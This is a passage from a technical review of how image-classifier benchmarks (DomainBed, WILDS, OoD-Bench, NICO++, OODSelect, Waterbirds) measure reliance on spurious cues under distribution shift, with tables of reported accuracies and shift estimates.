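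- Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, which alter the colour or angle of handwritten digits
- PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, which contain different styles of picture, such as photographs and drawings
- VLCS, which combines four older collections of photographs
- Terra Incognita, which uses the wildlife cameras of Beery and colleagues

For each data set, the DomainBed study hid one domain, trained networks on the others and tested them on the hidden one, then repeated this for every domain. Each method got 20 random choices of settings, such as the learning rate. The study ran the whole procedure three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

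Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also compared three ways of choosing among the 20 hyperparameter settings. One uses data set aside from the training domains. Another holds out each training domain in turn. The last uses data from the test domain, which they do not consider valid for a benchmark because a developer would not have that data.

When settings were chosen using held-out data from the training domains, ERM's accuracy averaged 67.0% across the seven data sets. The best method was CORAL, at 67.2%, which pushes a network's internal features to have the same averages and correlations in every domain. Invariant risk minimisation reached 66.0%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. ERM also beat the best published results on four of the data sets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, more varied alterations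 of the training images, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more data. They add that the same changes might improve other methods too.

Koh and colleagues got similar results on WILDS. On FMoW, ERM scored 32.3%, and the three alternatives scored between 30.0% and 31.7%. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments in which some groups are small minorities.

One explanation is that the methods do not work, because they fail to remove cues or remove useful information along with them. Another is that removing cues does not raise scores on these tests. If a cue helps as much in the hidden domain as in training, dropping it does not improve accuracy and may reduce it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this second explanation some support. They note that in every data set except Colored MNIST, the domain changes how the images look but probably carries no information about the true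 link between image and label. They also question whether these are the right data sets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons.

Their results for Colored MNIST show how much the choice of settings matters:

| How they chose the settings | ERM | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Data from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% |

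Invariant risk minimisation led by almost 12 points when the researchers could use the test domain to choose settings, but had no advantage when they couldn't. This is probably because colour helps on fresh data from the training domains, so choosing the settings that are most accurate there favours a network that uses colour. The search may have produced networks that relied less on colour and then discarded them. A method can therefore work but show no benefit if the developer picks the final model by a score that rewards using the cue.

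### Measuring which kind of shift a benchmark contains

To decide between the two explanations, it helps to know which benchmarks weaken cues at all. Ye and colleagues, whose OoD-Bench introduced the distinction between diversity shift and correlation shift, define each as a number. Let z be a value of the features that do not determine the label, such as a kind of ground. Let p be its probability in the training data and q its probability in the test data. They divide the values of z into two sets. S contains the values that occur in only one of the two data sets, and T contains those that occur in both. Then:

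- Diversity shift: D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz
- Correlation shift: D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Diversity shift is the share of each data set made up of feature values that the other lacks, averaged over the two. Correlation shift adds up how much the label's probabilities differ between the data sets for each feature value they share. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either data set.

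In the worked example, grass and sand are equally common in training and test, so the diversity shift is 0. The correlation shift is |0.95 − p|. It is 0.85 at p = 0.10, where the ground classifier fails badly, and 0.05 at p = 0.90, where the ground classifier still beats the shape classifier. It is also 0.05 at p = 1, where the ground predicts the label perfectly. The correlation shift measures how much the link between the cue and the label changed, but not in which direction, so a test can have a positive correlation shift without penalising reliance on the cue.

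Nobody can list all the features of a real photograph, so Ye and colleagues estimate both shifts with a neural network. They train it to guess whether an image and its label came from the training data or the test data. The network must learn features that differ between the two datasets, and they calculate the shifts from those features. As a check, they varied the link between colour and digit in Colored MNIST. The estimated correlation shift was 0.00 when the link did not change and rose steadily to 0.67 at the largest change.

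| Data set | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 |

The estimate for Camelyon17 is above the theoretical maximum of 1 and has an error of ±0.80, so it is only a rough guide. Ye and colleagues arranged their versions of CelebA and NICO to contain a cue. In CelebA, a celebrity's gender predicts hair colour in training. In NICO, the background predicts whether a photograph shows an animal or a vehicle.

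Of DomainBed's data sets in the table, only Colored MNIST has a large correlation shift, which fits the explanation that the benchmark gives little reward for removing cues. However, because S and T divide up the same feature values, a data set's diversity shift and correlation shift cannot add up to more than 1. Terra Incognita has a diversity shift of 0.92, so its correlation shift could be at most 0.08, whatever happened to its cues. The zero for Office-Home is more informative, because its correlation shift could have been as high as 0.83.

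The estimates can also overstate correlation shift. Ye and colleagues assume that core features relate to the label in the same way in both data sets. If fog made animals' shapes less reliable, that assumption would fail, and the estimate could count the change as a correlation shift. Some of ImageNet-V2's 0.49 might come from photographs that are harder to recognise.

### Do the methods help when the cue reverses?

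Ye and colleagues then ran ERM and 15 other methods on both kinds of data. None did consistently better than ERM on both. RSC, MMD and SagNet did better than ERM overall where diversity shift dominated and worse where correlation shift dominated. VREx and Group DRO showed the opposite pattern.

On Colored MNIST, invariant risk minimisation scored 60.2% and ERM 29.9%. The gap was much smaller on NICO, a dataset of photographs. In its training data, about 96% of animals and vehicles appeared against their usual background, such as forests for animals and beaches for vehicles. In the test data only 10% did, so a classifier that used only the background would have scored 10%. This is a severe test of reliance on the background, and a method that removed that reliance should have had room to improve on ERM. ERM scored 72.1%, while invariant risk minimisation scored 73.3% and the best method 74.3%,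 both with error margins of about two points.

On CelebA, the best methods scored 87.5% and ERM scored 87.2%. Gender did not predict hair colour in the test, so a model that used only gender would have scored 50%. The ERM model evidently used hair most of the time, so the other methods had less to correct.

Both explanations of the DomainBed result seem partly right. On most of its data sets, a model gains little by ignoring a cue, so they were unlikely to show the methods at their best. But when Ye and colleagues supplied photographs on which ignoring a cue would help, the methods mostly failed to achieve that gain. The researchers conclude that these methods were still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

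### A different pair of measures

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) instead divides shifts into covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur, P(X), and concept shift, a change in which label goes with a given input, P(Y|X). With no restriction on the kind of model, and errors scored from 0 to 1, its measure of covariate shift is ½ ∫ |p_train(x) − p_test(x)| dx. Its measure of concept shift is how often the correct labelling rules for the two data sets give different labels to the same input.

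These categories do not match those of Ye and colleagues. A clear photograph of a cow on sand shows a cow in any data set, so adding more cows on sand to a test set is a covariate shift, as is switching to cartoon cows. A large covariate shift can therefore come from conflict cases, which expose reliance on a cue, or from new styles of picture, which may not.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark needs a large covariate shift and a small concept shift, since no model can learn a labelling rule that changes without warning. They estimate that NICO++ has a covariate shift of 0.34 and a concept shift of 0.15 to 0.19, while PACS has a similar covariate shift but a concept shift of 0.43 to 0.54. The figure for PACS is high even though a sketch of a dog has the same correct label as a photograph of one, because they approximate each labelling rule with a model trained on that data set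 and count any failure to carry over to the other data set as concept shift. A model that relied on a cue that reverses between the data sets would also fail to carry over, so benchmark builders who prefer a low concept shift may reject the shifts that expose reliance on such cues.

In the main NICO++ test, the background is unlikely to become a cue because all 80 categories appear in the same ten settings, such as grass and water. Zhang and colleagues also made a version in which a setting could be paired with one category in training and another in the test. On that version, the best method beat ordinary training by 3.2 points (77.4% against 74.2%). In a version without such links between the main settings and the categories, the largest gain over ordinary training was 1.6 points. The difference is small, but it is in the direction one would expect if methods gain more when relying on a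 cue lowers the test score.

### When pretraining has already covered the new domain

All these comparisons depend on the test domain being new to the model, but often it isn't, because developers build most image classifiers by fine-tuning a network pretrained on a larger collection, usually ImageNet. When photographs are the hidden domain in PACS, the network trains on the paintings, cartoons and sketches from PACS, but it has already learned from ImageNet's labelled photographs.

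In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by training either only the last layer of a pretrained network, which leaves its ImageNet features unchanged, or the whole network. If success on the hidden domain came mainly from the other domains in the benchmark, training the whole network should work much better. They also measured how far each domain's images differ from ImageNet's using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images.

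| Hidden domain in PACS | Distance from ImageNet (FID) | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 104 | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| Art | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| Sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

For photographs, training the whole network instead of only the last layer added nothing, so a score of 97% on "unseen" photographs mostly reflects what the network had already learned from ImageNet. Training the whole network helped more as the hidden domain became less like ImageNet. On Office-Home, training only the last layer was better on average, scoring 67.9% compared with 65.5%.

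Yu and colleagues recommend starting from a network pretrained on images without labels, or from one with no pretraining. With one network pretrained without labels, the whole-network version regained its lead on Office-Home, 57.3% to 43.4%. They interpret this result as a sign of less leakage, but it is weaker evidence than the table, because features learned without labels may need more adjustment for classification whether or not any test information leaked. Such pretraining also often used ImageNet's images, though not their labels.

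A developer can also leak information about the test domain by hand, by choosing settings that happen to suit it. Yu and colleagues found that requiring the same settings for three test domains reduced the benefit of this leakage by 35% to 79%, so they recommend testing each trained model on several domains.

Pretraining on web data makes it even harder to find a new domain. CLIP learned from captioned images from across the internet, including sketches, paintings and cartoons as well as photographs. To test how much of CLIP's success depends on this variety, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) sorted LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images, into one subset with only natural images and another with only renditions such as drawings. Training CLIP on just one of these subsets lowered its performance on other domains to about the level of models trained on ImageNet.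 The paper concludes that handling unfamiliar styles remains an unsolved problem even with very large data sets.

If a model has already been trained on millions of sketches from the web, a high score on sketches is much like an in-distribution score, and the model can get one by using cues that are common to sketches everywhere. That may be fine for someone who needs a model for sketches. Web data may also weaken some cues, since it includes pictures of cows on beaches.

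### Current use

Researchers still treat both suites as standard. The second version of WILDS adds unlabelled data to eight of the data sets. It keeps the same labelled data and metrics, so new results remain comparable with the original ones.

In their 2026 study of numerical tables, Dimitriadis and colleagues cite WILDS and DomainBed, including DomainBed's finding about ERM, and adopt the division into diversity and correlation shift. They chose which regions to cut out of the training data with an automatic search that repeatedly trained models and moved the region to wherever the models did worse. Like the selection rule for WILDS, this search finds shifts that are hard for models, whether or not the shifts stop a cue from predicting the target.

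## Comparing many models: accuracy on the line and what averages hide

One model's score on PACS or Camelyon17 can't show whether the new data weakened a cue, but comparing many models' scores might, because models rely on cues to different degrees. In the worked example, once the ground cue had weakened enough, the models that relied on it most had the highest ID accuracy and the lowest OOD accuracy.

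### How researchers read the plots

A researcher trains many models on the same data, varying their architecture, settings or random seed, and plots each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. If the points lie along a rising straight line, this pattern is called accuracy on the line.

Researchers usually convert the accuracies to a probit scale first, using Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a small gain removes a large share of the remaining errors. Going from 95% to 99% moves a model 0.68 units, almost twice as far as going from 90% to 95%. A set of models is on a line if, for some constant a and a small tolerance ε, every model f satisfies:

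|Φ⁻¹(acc_ID(f)) − a·Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD(f))| ≤ ε

The line rises if a is positive and falls if a is negative. The usual summary is the Pearson correlation R, which is 1 for a perfect rising line, −1 for a perfect falling line and near 0 for no linear trend. R measures how closely the points follow a line, not the line's slope or height, so it can be 1 even if every model loses a lot of accuracy on the new data.

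*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) made the pattern widely known. It reported strong correlations between models' accuracy on the old data and on the new for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard photograph collections, and for a synthetic task about the poses of objects. It also found them for FMoW and iWildCam, the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. Models do much worse on the new data in both WILDS datasets, but those that did better on the old data generally still did better on the new.

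This was convenient for developers, who could pick the model with the highest ID accuracy and expect it to do well elsewhere. Many researchers also concluded that harmful cues must be rare in practice, because a harmful cue should produce a falling line and falling lines hardly ever appeared.

That conclusion depends on which models are plotted, since a trade-off won't show if they all rely on the cue about equally. It also depends on the OOD average, which may mix examples where the cue helps with examples where it misleads.

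### Falling lines in real data

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier studies had compared too narrow a range of models. They started with ten tumour-detection networks that the makers of Camelyon17 had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ordinary models.

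They also trained 24,000 models with a method that makes classifiers differ. The method trains 24 last layers at once and penalizes pairs that respond to the same changes in the features. Some of these models therefore have to use features that ordinary training would neglect.

Within most of the ten networks, the ordinary models with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The trend was slight because their ID accuracies were similar, and in some cases it was visible only on an enlarged plot. It was obvious among the more varied models, whose OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell, so the model that did best on the training hospitals was not the best for the new hospital.

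Teney and colleagues could also make the trade-off disappear by keeping only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together. The points then formed a vertical band, as they had in an earlier large study. Differences between the networks had hidden the trade-off within each one.

They tested five more data sets with ordinary training and other well-known methods, and found falling trends in four. In one, a language model sorted abstracts of scientific papers into 172 subject categories, with training and test abstracts from different periods. They also found falling trends in the results of earlier researchers, who had not always drawn attention to them. One group had identified a subset of CIFAR-10-like photographs, CIFAR-10-Neg, on which classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy did worse.

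A developer would not normally train the varied models in the Camelyon17 experiment, so the experiment is better evidence that a trade-off exists than of how often it matters. But where the trade-off exists, a developer who chooses models by ID accuracy will tend to discard those with the best OOD accuracy. The same problem affected the choice of settings for Colored MNIST in DomainBed.

### Wrong labels can turn the line downward

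Whether the line rises or falls also depends on how many training labels are wrong. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained small networks on coloured digits, with colour as a cue, and mislabelled some of the digits. They trained every network until it matched all its training labels, including the wrong ones. The test digits had correct labels and a weaker link with colour. OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy when few training labels were wrong, but fell as ID accuracy rose when many were wrong.

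They repeated this with more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world predicted the label. They used the original OOD test from WILDS.

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | Rising |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | Yes | Falling |
| Corrupted with probability 0.5 | No, for example because training stopped early | Rising, but more weakly |

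To fit a mislabeled image, a network has to distinguish it from similar images with the right label. The core features indicate the right label, so the network relies on nuisance features, which are parts of the input that are irrelevant to the answer. This may do little harm on data like the training data, but it can do a lot of harm when the nuisance features shift.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Suppose a classifier puts weight on k nuisance features, and the new data change only nuisance features. Let τ and M be the smallest and largest sizes of those weights. Let γ be how far the shift pushes against the classifier's answer on average, per unit of weight, and let σ describe the shift's random spread. C is the largest score by which the classifier favoured the positive label before the shift. If the average push is enough to overcome that score,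 the probability that a positive answer changes is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where:

Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

For example, suppose every weight is 1, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 10. Each nuisance feature has only a small effect, but the effects add up. The answer changes at least 71% of the time with 40 nuisance features, and more than 99.9% of the time with 100.

Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. If a fixed share of labels is wrong, a larger data set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a linear simulation with wrong labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

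A corruption rate of 0.5 is extreme, and the line on FMoW fell only when the networks had memorised the errors. The experiment with correct labels may be more relevant to ordinary practice. The researchers planted region as a cue in that experiment, and the line still rose, so a rising line does not show that the training data were free of cues.

### The audit of standard benchmarks

Salaudeen and colleagues audited benchmarks, including image data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most leading ones show accuracy on the line and so may not expose reliance on cues. They list a few exceptions and recommend looking for more in natural interventions, such as a pandemic. A pandemic might change which patients a hospital scans and how staff position them, without changing what a collapsed lung looks like.

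According to Stanford HAI's summary, they recommend preferring benchmarks that don't show accuracy on the line, not averaging results across data sets, and reconsidering how to select models. The advice about averaging applies to DomainBed's main comparison, which averaged results over seven data sets, including Colored MNIST. A method that helped only when a cue reversed would have had little effect on that average.

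A test can be poor even if its results don't form a rising line. If the new images are so unfamiliar that every model guesses, the points form a flat line near chance. The experiments with wrong labels also show that a researcher can reverse a line's slope without changing the test data.

### How an average can rise while a group falls

The audit judged each test set as a whole, but a set can be on the line overall and still contain many examples on which better models do worse. In the earlier example of cows and camels, shape was right 85% of the time in training and the ground was right 95% of the time. Models A, B and C follow the ground in 20%, 50% and 80% of photographs and the shape in the rest. The test set has 10,000 new photographs, 9,000 with animals on their usual ground and 1,000 with animals on the other kind.

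| Model | ID accuracy | 9,000 on usual ground | 1,000 on unusual ground | All 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 87% | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| B | 90% | 92.5% | 42.5% | 87.5% |
| C | 93% | 97% | 17% | 89% |

Plotting the last column against ID accuracy gives a rising line. Model C has the highest overall accuracy both before and after the shift, but on unusual ground it is right only 17% of the time, a quarter as often as model A. The overall plot hides this reversal because the larger group outweighs the smaller one in the average.

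Researchers can separate the groups here because they know the ground is a cue. With tissue slides or X-rays, they often don't know what to sort by.

### OODSelect: searching for the hidden group

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such groups without naming a cue. Their method, OODSelect, starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each OOD example. An entry is 1 if the model classified the example correctly and 0 if it did not. A selection s picks S of the columns, and a model's accuracy on the selection, acc_OOD^s, is the average of its entries there. For a given S, the aim is to make this as low as possible:

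corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD^s)

Both accuracies are on the probit scale. The models and their ID accuracies stay fixed, and only the choice of OOD examples varies. There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so the method gives each example a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise:

corr(acc_ID, acc_OOD^s) + c(S − Σ s_j)²

The second term, whose strength is c, keeps the total weight close to S.

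The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each data set. The image models ranged from early networks to vision transformers, and the text models included BERT and GPT-2. The researchers used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose the best version of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations.

Their most striking result concerns chest X-rays. The models learned from four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the researchers tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth, MIMIC-CXR. The correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all the images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000, about 77% of them. A separate table in the paper, based on repeated resampling, gives a weaker −0.46 for a subset of that size and −0.97 for one of 40,000, which is still more than half the images.

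They counted a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a clear reversal. The next table shows the largest subset that met this standard in each data set, with figures from the resampling analysis. It includes the Spearman rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so limits the influence of a few unusual ones.

| OOD test data | R on all examples | Largest reversed subset | R on the subset | Rank correlation on the subset |
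|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

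Salaudeen and colleagues report that their conclusions do not change when they use rank correlation instead of R. That is true for most of the data sets, but the sign changes for hospital 5 and PACS. A few unusual models may have caused the negative R on both.

PACS is the clearest contrast to the X-rays. Its OOD images are sketches, and the search found a reversal in at most 6% of them, which the researchers acknowledge may be too small and noisy a selection to be informative. Models that did better on the training styles also did better on nearly all the sketches. This is what one would expect if the sketches are unfamiliar but contain no strong misleading cue. However, the earlier estimates of correlation shift don't explain why PACS differs from Terra Incognita, since they were zero for both.

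On Camelyon17, the strong rising line here comes from 944 models with many different architectures, while the falling lines in the study by Teney and colleagues come from models that share most of a network. The two results are compatible because good networks can be more accurate than poor ones at every hospital, even if fitting the training hospitals more closely makes each network less accurate at other hospitals.

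### What the controls rule out

A search designed to produce a negative correlation will usually produce one on the models it used, because it can select from thousands of images those that the more accurate models happened to get wrong. The main safeguard is to test the selected images on held-out models. If the errors were accidents of particular training runs, new models would not repeat them. The correlation on the held-out 20% of models would then return to its usual positive value, but it stayed negative in most of the data sets.

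The held-out models had the same training data as the others, though, and often similar architectures. The researchers therefore ran a stricter version that used different architectures for each step, for example ResNets to help choose the subset and vision transformers for the final test. On the X-rays, the correlation changed in strength but stayed negative, so the pattern doesn't depend on one family of networks. But all the families learned from the same images and labels, and would share any error caused by that data.

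Several other comparisons narrow down what the subsets contain:

- Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, 0.84 for 55,000 X-rays, so a smaller test set does not in itself cause a reversal.
- The images that models most often misclassified mostly gave correlations near zero or above. For 40,000 X-rays the figure was 0.64, compared with −0.97 for the subset that OODSelect chose.
- The images least like the training images, as measured by CLIP's features, often gave positive correlations too.
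- The proportion of X-rays labelled as normal was 39% in the subset of 55,000 and 38% overall, so the search had not just collected images with one of the two labels.

The comparison with misclassified images is less convincing for small subsets. Many of those correlations are exactly zero, probably because no model classified any of the images correctly, so the models did not differ in accuracy. For 7,500 X-rays the correlation was −0.44, so difficult images alone can produce a moderate reversal.

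Wrong or inconsistent labels in the test set could also produce a pattern that passes all the held-out checks. The X-ray collections have different annotation guidelines, so suppose some images labeled normal in MIMIC-CXR would be labeled abnormal in the other four. Models that had learned the original standard well would be marked wrong on these images, while weaker models would sometimes match the label by accident. The same pattern would appear in new models and new architectures, even though none of them had relied on a cue.

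### Why the size of the subset can mislead

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the model with the best average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. The correlations do not imply that better models fail up to three-quarters of patients.

The cows and camels example shows why. In 1,350 of the 10,000 test photographs, the ground indicates the right animal and the shape indicates the wrong one. Removing these leaves 8,650 photographs, on which accuracy falls from 96.3% for model A to 93.4% for B and 90.4% for C, so the correlation is almost exactly −1 across 86.5% of the test set. But the three models differ on only the 850 photographs where the shape indicates the right animal and the ground indicates the wrong one. On the other 7,800, both features indicate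 the same animal, so all three models give the same answer. Those photographs enlarge the subset without contributing to the reversal.

The same thing would happen without a shift. In 10,000 new photographs like the training data, there are 1,425 in which the ground suggests the correct label and the shape suggests the wrong one. Removing these leaves 8,575 photographs on which the models that use the ground more do worse. Since ordinary ID data can therefore contain a large reversed subset, running the same search there would give a baseline for judging how much the new hospital or camera contributes to the reversal.

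OODSelect establishes that more accurate models reliably get wrong some examples that less accurate models get right. This can happen even when OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy overall. The finding supports Salaudeen and colleagues' conclusion, in the published abstract, that the positive correlation can be an artefact of combining different kinds of OOD example. OODSelect alone does not show how many examples are affected or whether a cue is the reason.

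### Finding out what the subset has in common

For the X-rays, the researchers could compare patients in the subset with those in the whole test set. "Pleural Other", a category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole test set. There were also statistically significant differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. Doctors could investigate these differences, but they don't show what the models used, and with 55,000 images even a small difference can be statistically significant.

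In Terra Incognita, the selected images included partly hidden bobcats and infrared photographs, while the excluded images included bobcats centred in the frame in daylight. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest daylight as a possible cue. Testing that would require changing the lighting in a photograph without changing the bobcat.

They also tried to automate the explanation. One AI model wrote captions for the images, another proposed phrases that might distinguish the selected images, and CLIP ranked the phrases. The results were unreliable. For VLCS, a set of everyday photographs of things such as cars and chairs, one suggested phrase was "x-ray or radiographic". Some cues may have no simple description, since models can predict a patient's race from an X-ray using features that people have not yet been able to see.

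*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares algorithms that predict how well models will perform on OOD data. The algorithms failed on data sets whose groups came from a strong spurious correlation. To check whether the division into groups was to blame, the researchers divided PACS by category, which creates groups without such a correlation. The predictions then worked reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. PACS differs from the other data sets in other ways too, but the result fits the view that a strong cue makes it harder to predict which models will do well on OOD data.

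### Models that never had a defined training set

The researchers also tested vision-language models on the subsets without any further training. The reversals disappeared. Even the weakest correlations between accuracy on the original ID data and accuracy on the selected images were positive:

| Data set | Weakest correlation for vision-language models |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
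| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that the models are robust to spurious correlations. If the models had never trained on these collections, the "ID" images were as new to them as the selected ones, so the plot compares two OOD tests. If the models had trained on them, which is possible because many of the collections are public, all the images were in-distribution.

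The method needs an in-distribution (ID) score that rises when a model uses the cue. A network trained on X-rays from four collections can learn a mark that is correlated with disease in those collections, which will raise its ID accuracy. A model trained on web data would not be expected to learn that mark, but it may rely on other cues from its own training data. To find those cues in the same way, researchers would need held-out data that represent its training data, and a set of comparable models that differ in how much they use the cues.

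## Group tests: measuring accuracy where the cue misleads

OODSelect searches for hidden groups when nobody has identified a cue. Researchers who suspect a specific cue can use a simpler method. They label every test example with its class and cue value, group the examples by these two labels, and calculate the accuracy in each group. The lowest of these accuracies is the worst-group accuracy.

Cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. In the worked example, the ground classifier gets every cow on grass right and every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The shape classifier scores 85% in all four groups. These figures do not depend on p, the share of test photographs in which the ground is right. At p = 0.90, the ground classifier's average accuracy is five points higher than the shape classifier's, but its worst-group accuracy is still 0%. A higher p leaves fewer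 conflict cases, which only makes the estimate less precise.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds, one of the most widely used group tests. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The model must decide whether each bird is a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In training, 95% of each type appear on their usual background, which gives these groups:

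| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

In the test set, half of each type appear on each background. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so the average estimates ID accuracy. A classifier that used only the background would average 95% but score 0% on both groups of conflict cases.

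They compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which trains a model to do well on whichever group it currently handles worst. Group DRO looks for the network weights θ that solve:

min_θ max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i)

Here n_g is the number of training examples in group g, and ℓ is the loss (a measure of error) on one example. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and scales each update to the network by the weight of the example's group. It needs group labels during training but not afterwards.

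| Training of a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds | ERM: average | ERM: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Stopped after one pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

All six average accuracies lie within about four points of each other, while the worst-group accuracies range from 6.7% to 86.0%. In the last row, ERM has the slightly better average, but its worst-group accuracy is close to the 0% that a background-only classifier would score. The scarcity of waterbirds in training may also have contributed to that low accuracy.

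Group DRO helps less under standard settings because the network can memorise every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then almost zero in every group, so group DRO has little left to reduce in the worst one. A strong regularisation penalty or early stopping prevents memorisation, and the objective then determines which training examples the network gets wrong.

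Small groups are also easier to overfit. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy with the strong penalty from 84.6% to 90.5%. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. ERM still had the higher average accuracy, 97.0% against 93.5%, so a developer who looked only at averages would have chosen ERM.

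CelebA has the same design, with gender as the cue for hair colour. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the same search, ERM averaged 94.9% but scored 47.8% on its worst group, while group DRO averaged 92.9% and scored 88.9% on its worst group. The task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions an identity such as a religion or gender. A model may learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity.

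### Test sets that reverse or reassign the cue

When the cue points to the wrong answer in every test case, average accuracy is already accuracy on conflict cases, which is what a group test is meant to measure. Colored MNIST comes close, since colour matches the label for only 10% of the test digits. Arjovsky and colleagues found that ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network that saw the digits only in grey scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set, so the test digits were no harder to read.

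Guessing would have given 50%. If colour had merely become unrelated to the label in the test, a network that followed colour would also have scored about 50%, as would one that could not extract any information from the images. A score far below chance rules out guessing, because the network must be following something that now usually indicates the wrong label. If it followed colour on some images and the digit's shape on the rest, a score of 17.1% would correspond to following colour on about 89% of all the images.

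*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with realistic pictures. It contains 152,064 computer-generated images of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In one version, 97% of bulldogs in the first training set and 87% in the second are in a desert, and most labradors are on dirt. The rest of both breeds are on a beach. In the test, every bulldog is on dirt and every labrador is in a desert, and the other two breeds swap backgrounds in the same way. A classifier that had learned only the usual backgrounds would score 0%, while random guessing would score 25%.

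A second version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds. In training, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in jungles, while labradors and corgis appear in snow and on beaches. The background therefore narrows the answer to two breeds but doesn't show which of the two is correct. In the test, the pairs swap backgrounds.

ERM with a small pretrained network scored between 65.7% and 72.2% on the three one-to-one versions and between 47.0% and 72.5% on the three with pairs, so the network must have used the dogs much of the time. All three versions of each kind reassign the backgrounds completely, so the strength of the reversal does not explain why some are harder. Lynch and colleagues chose the combinations partly by how badly ERM did on them, and do not say why the scores differ. Some breeds may be harder to make out against some backgrounds.

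### Which group differences the methods can reduce

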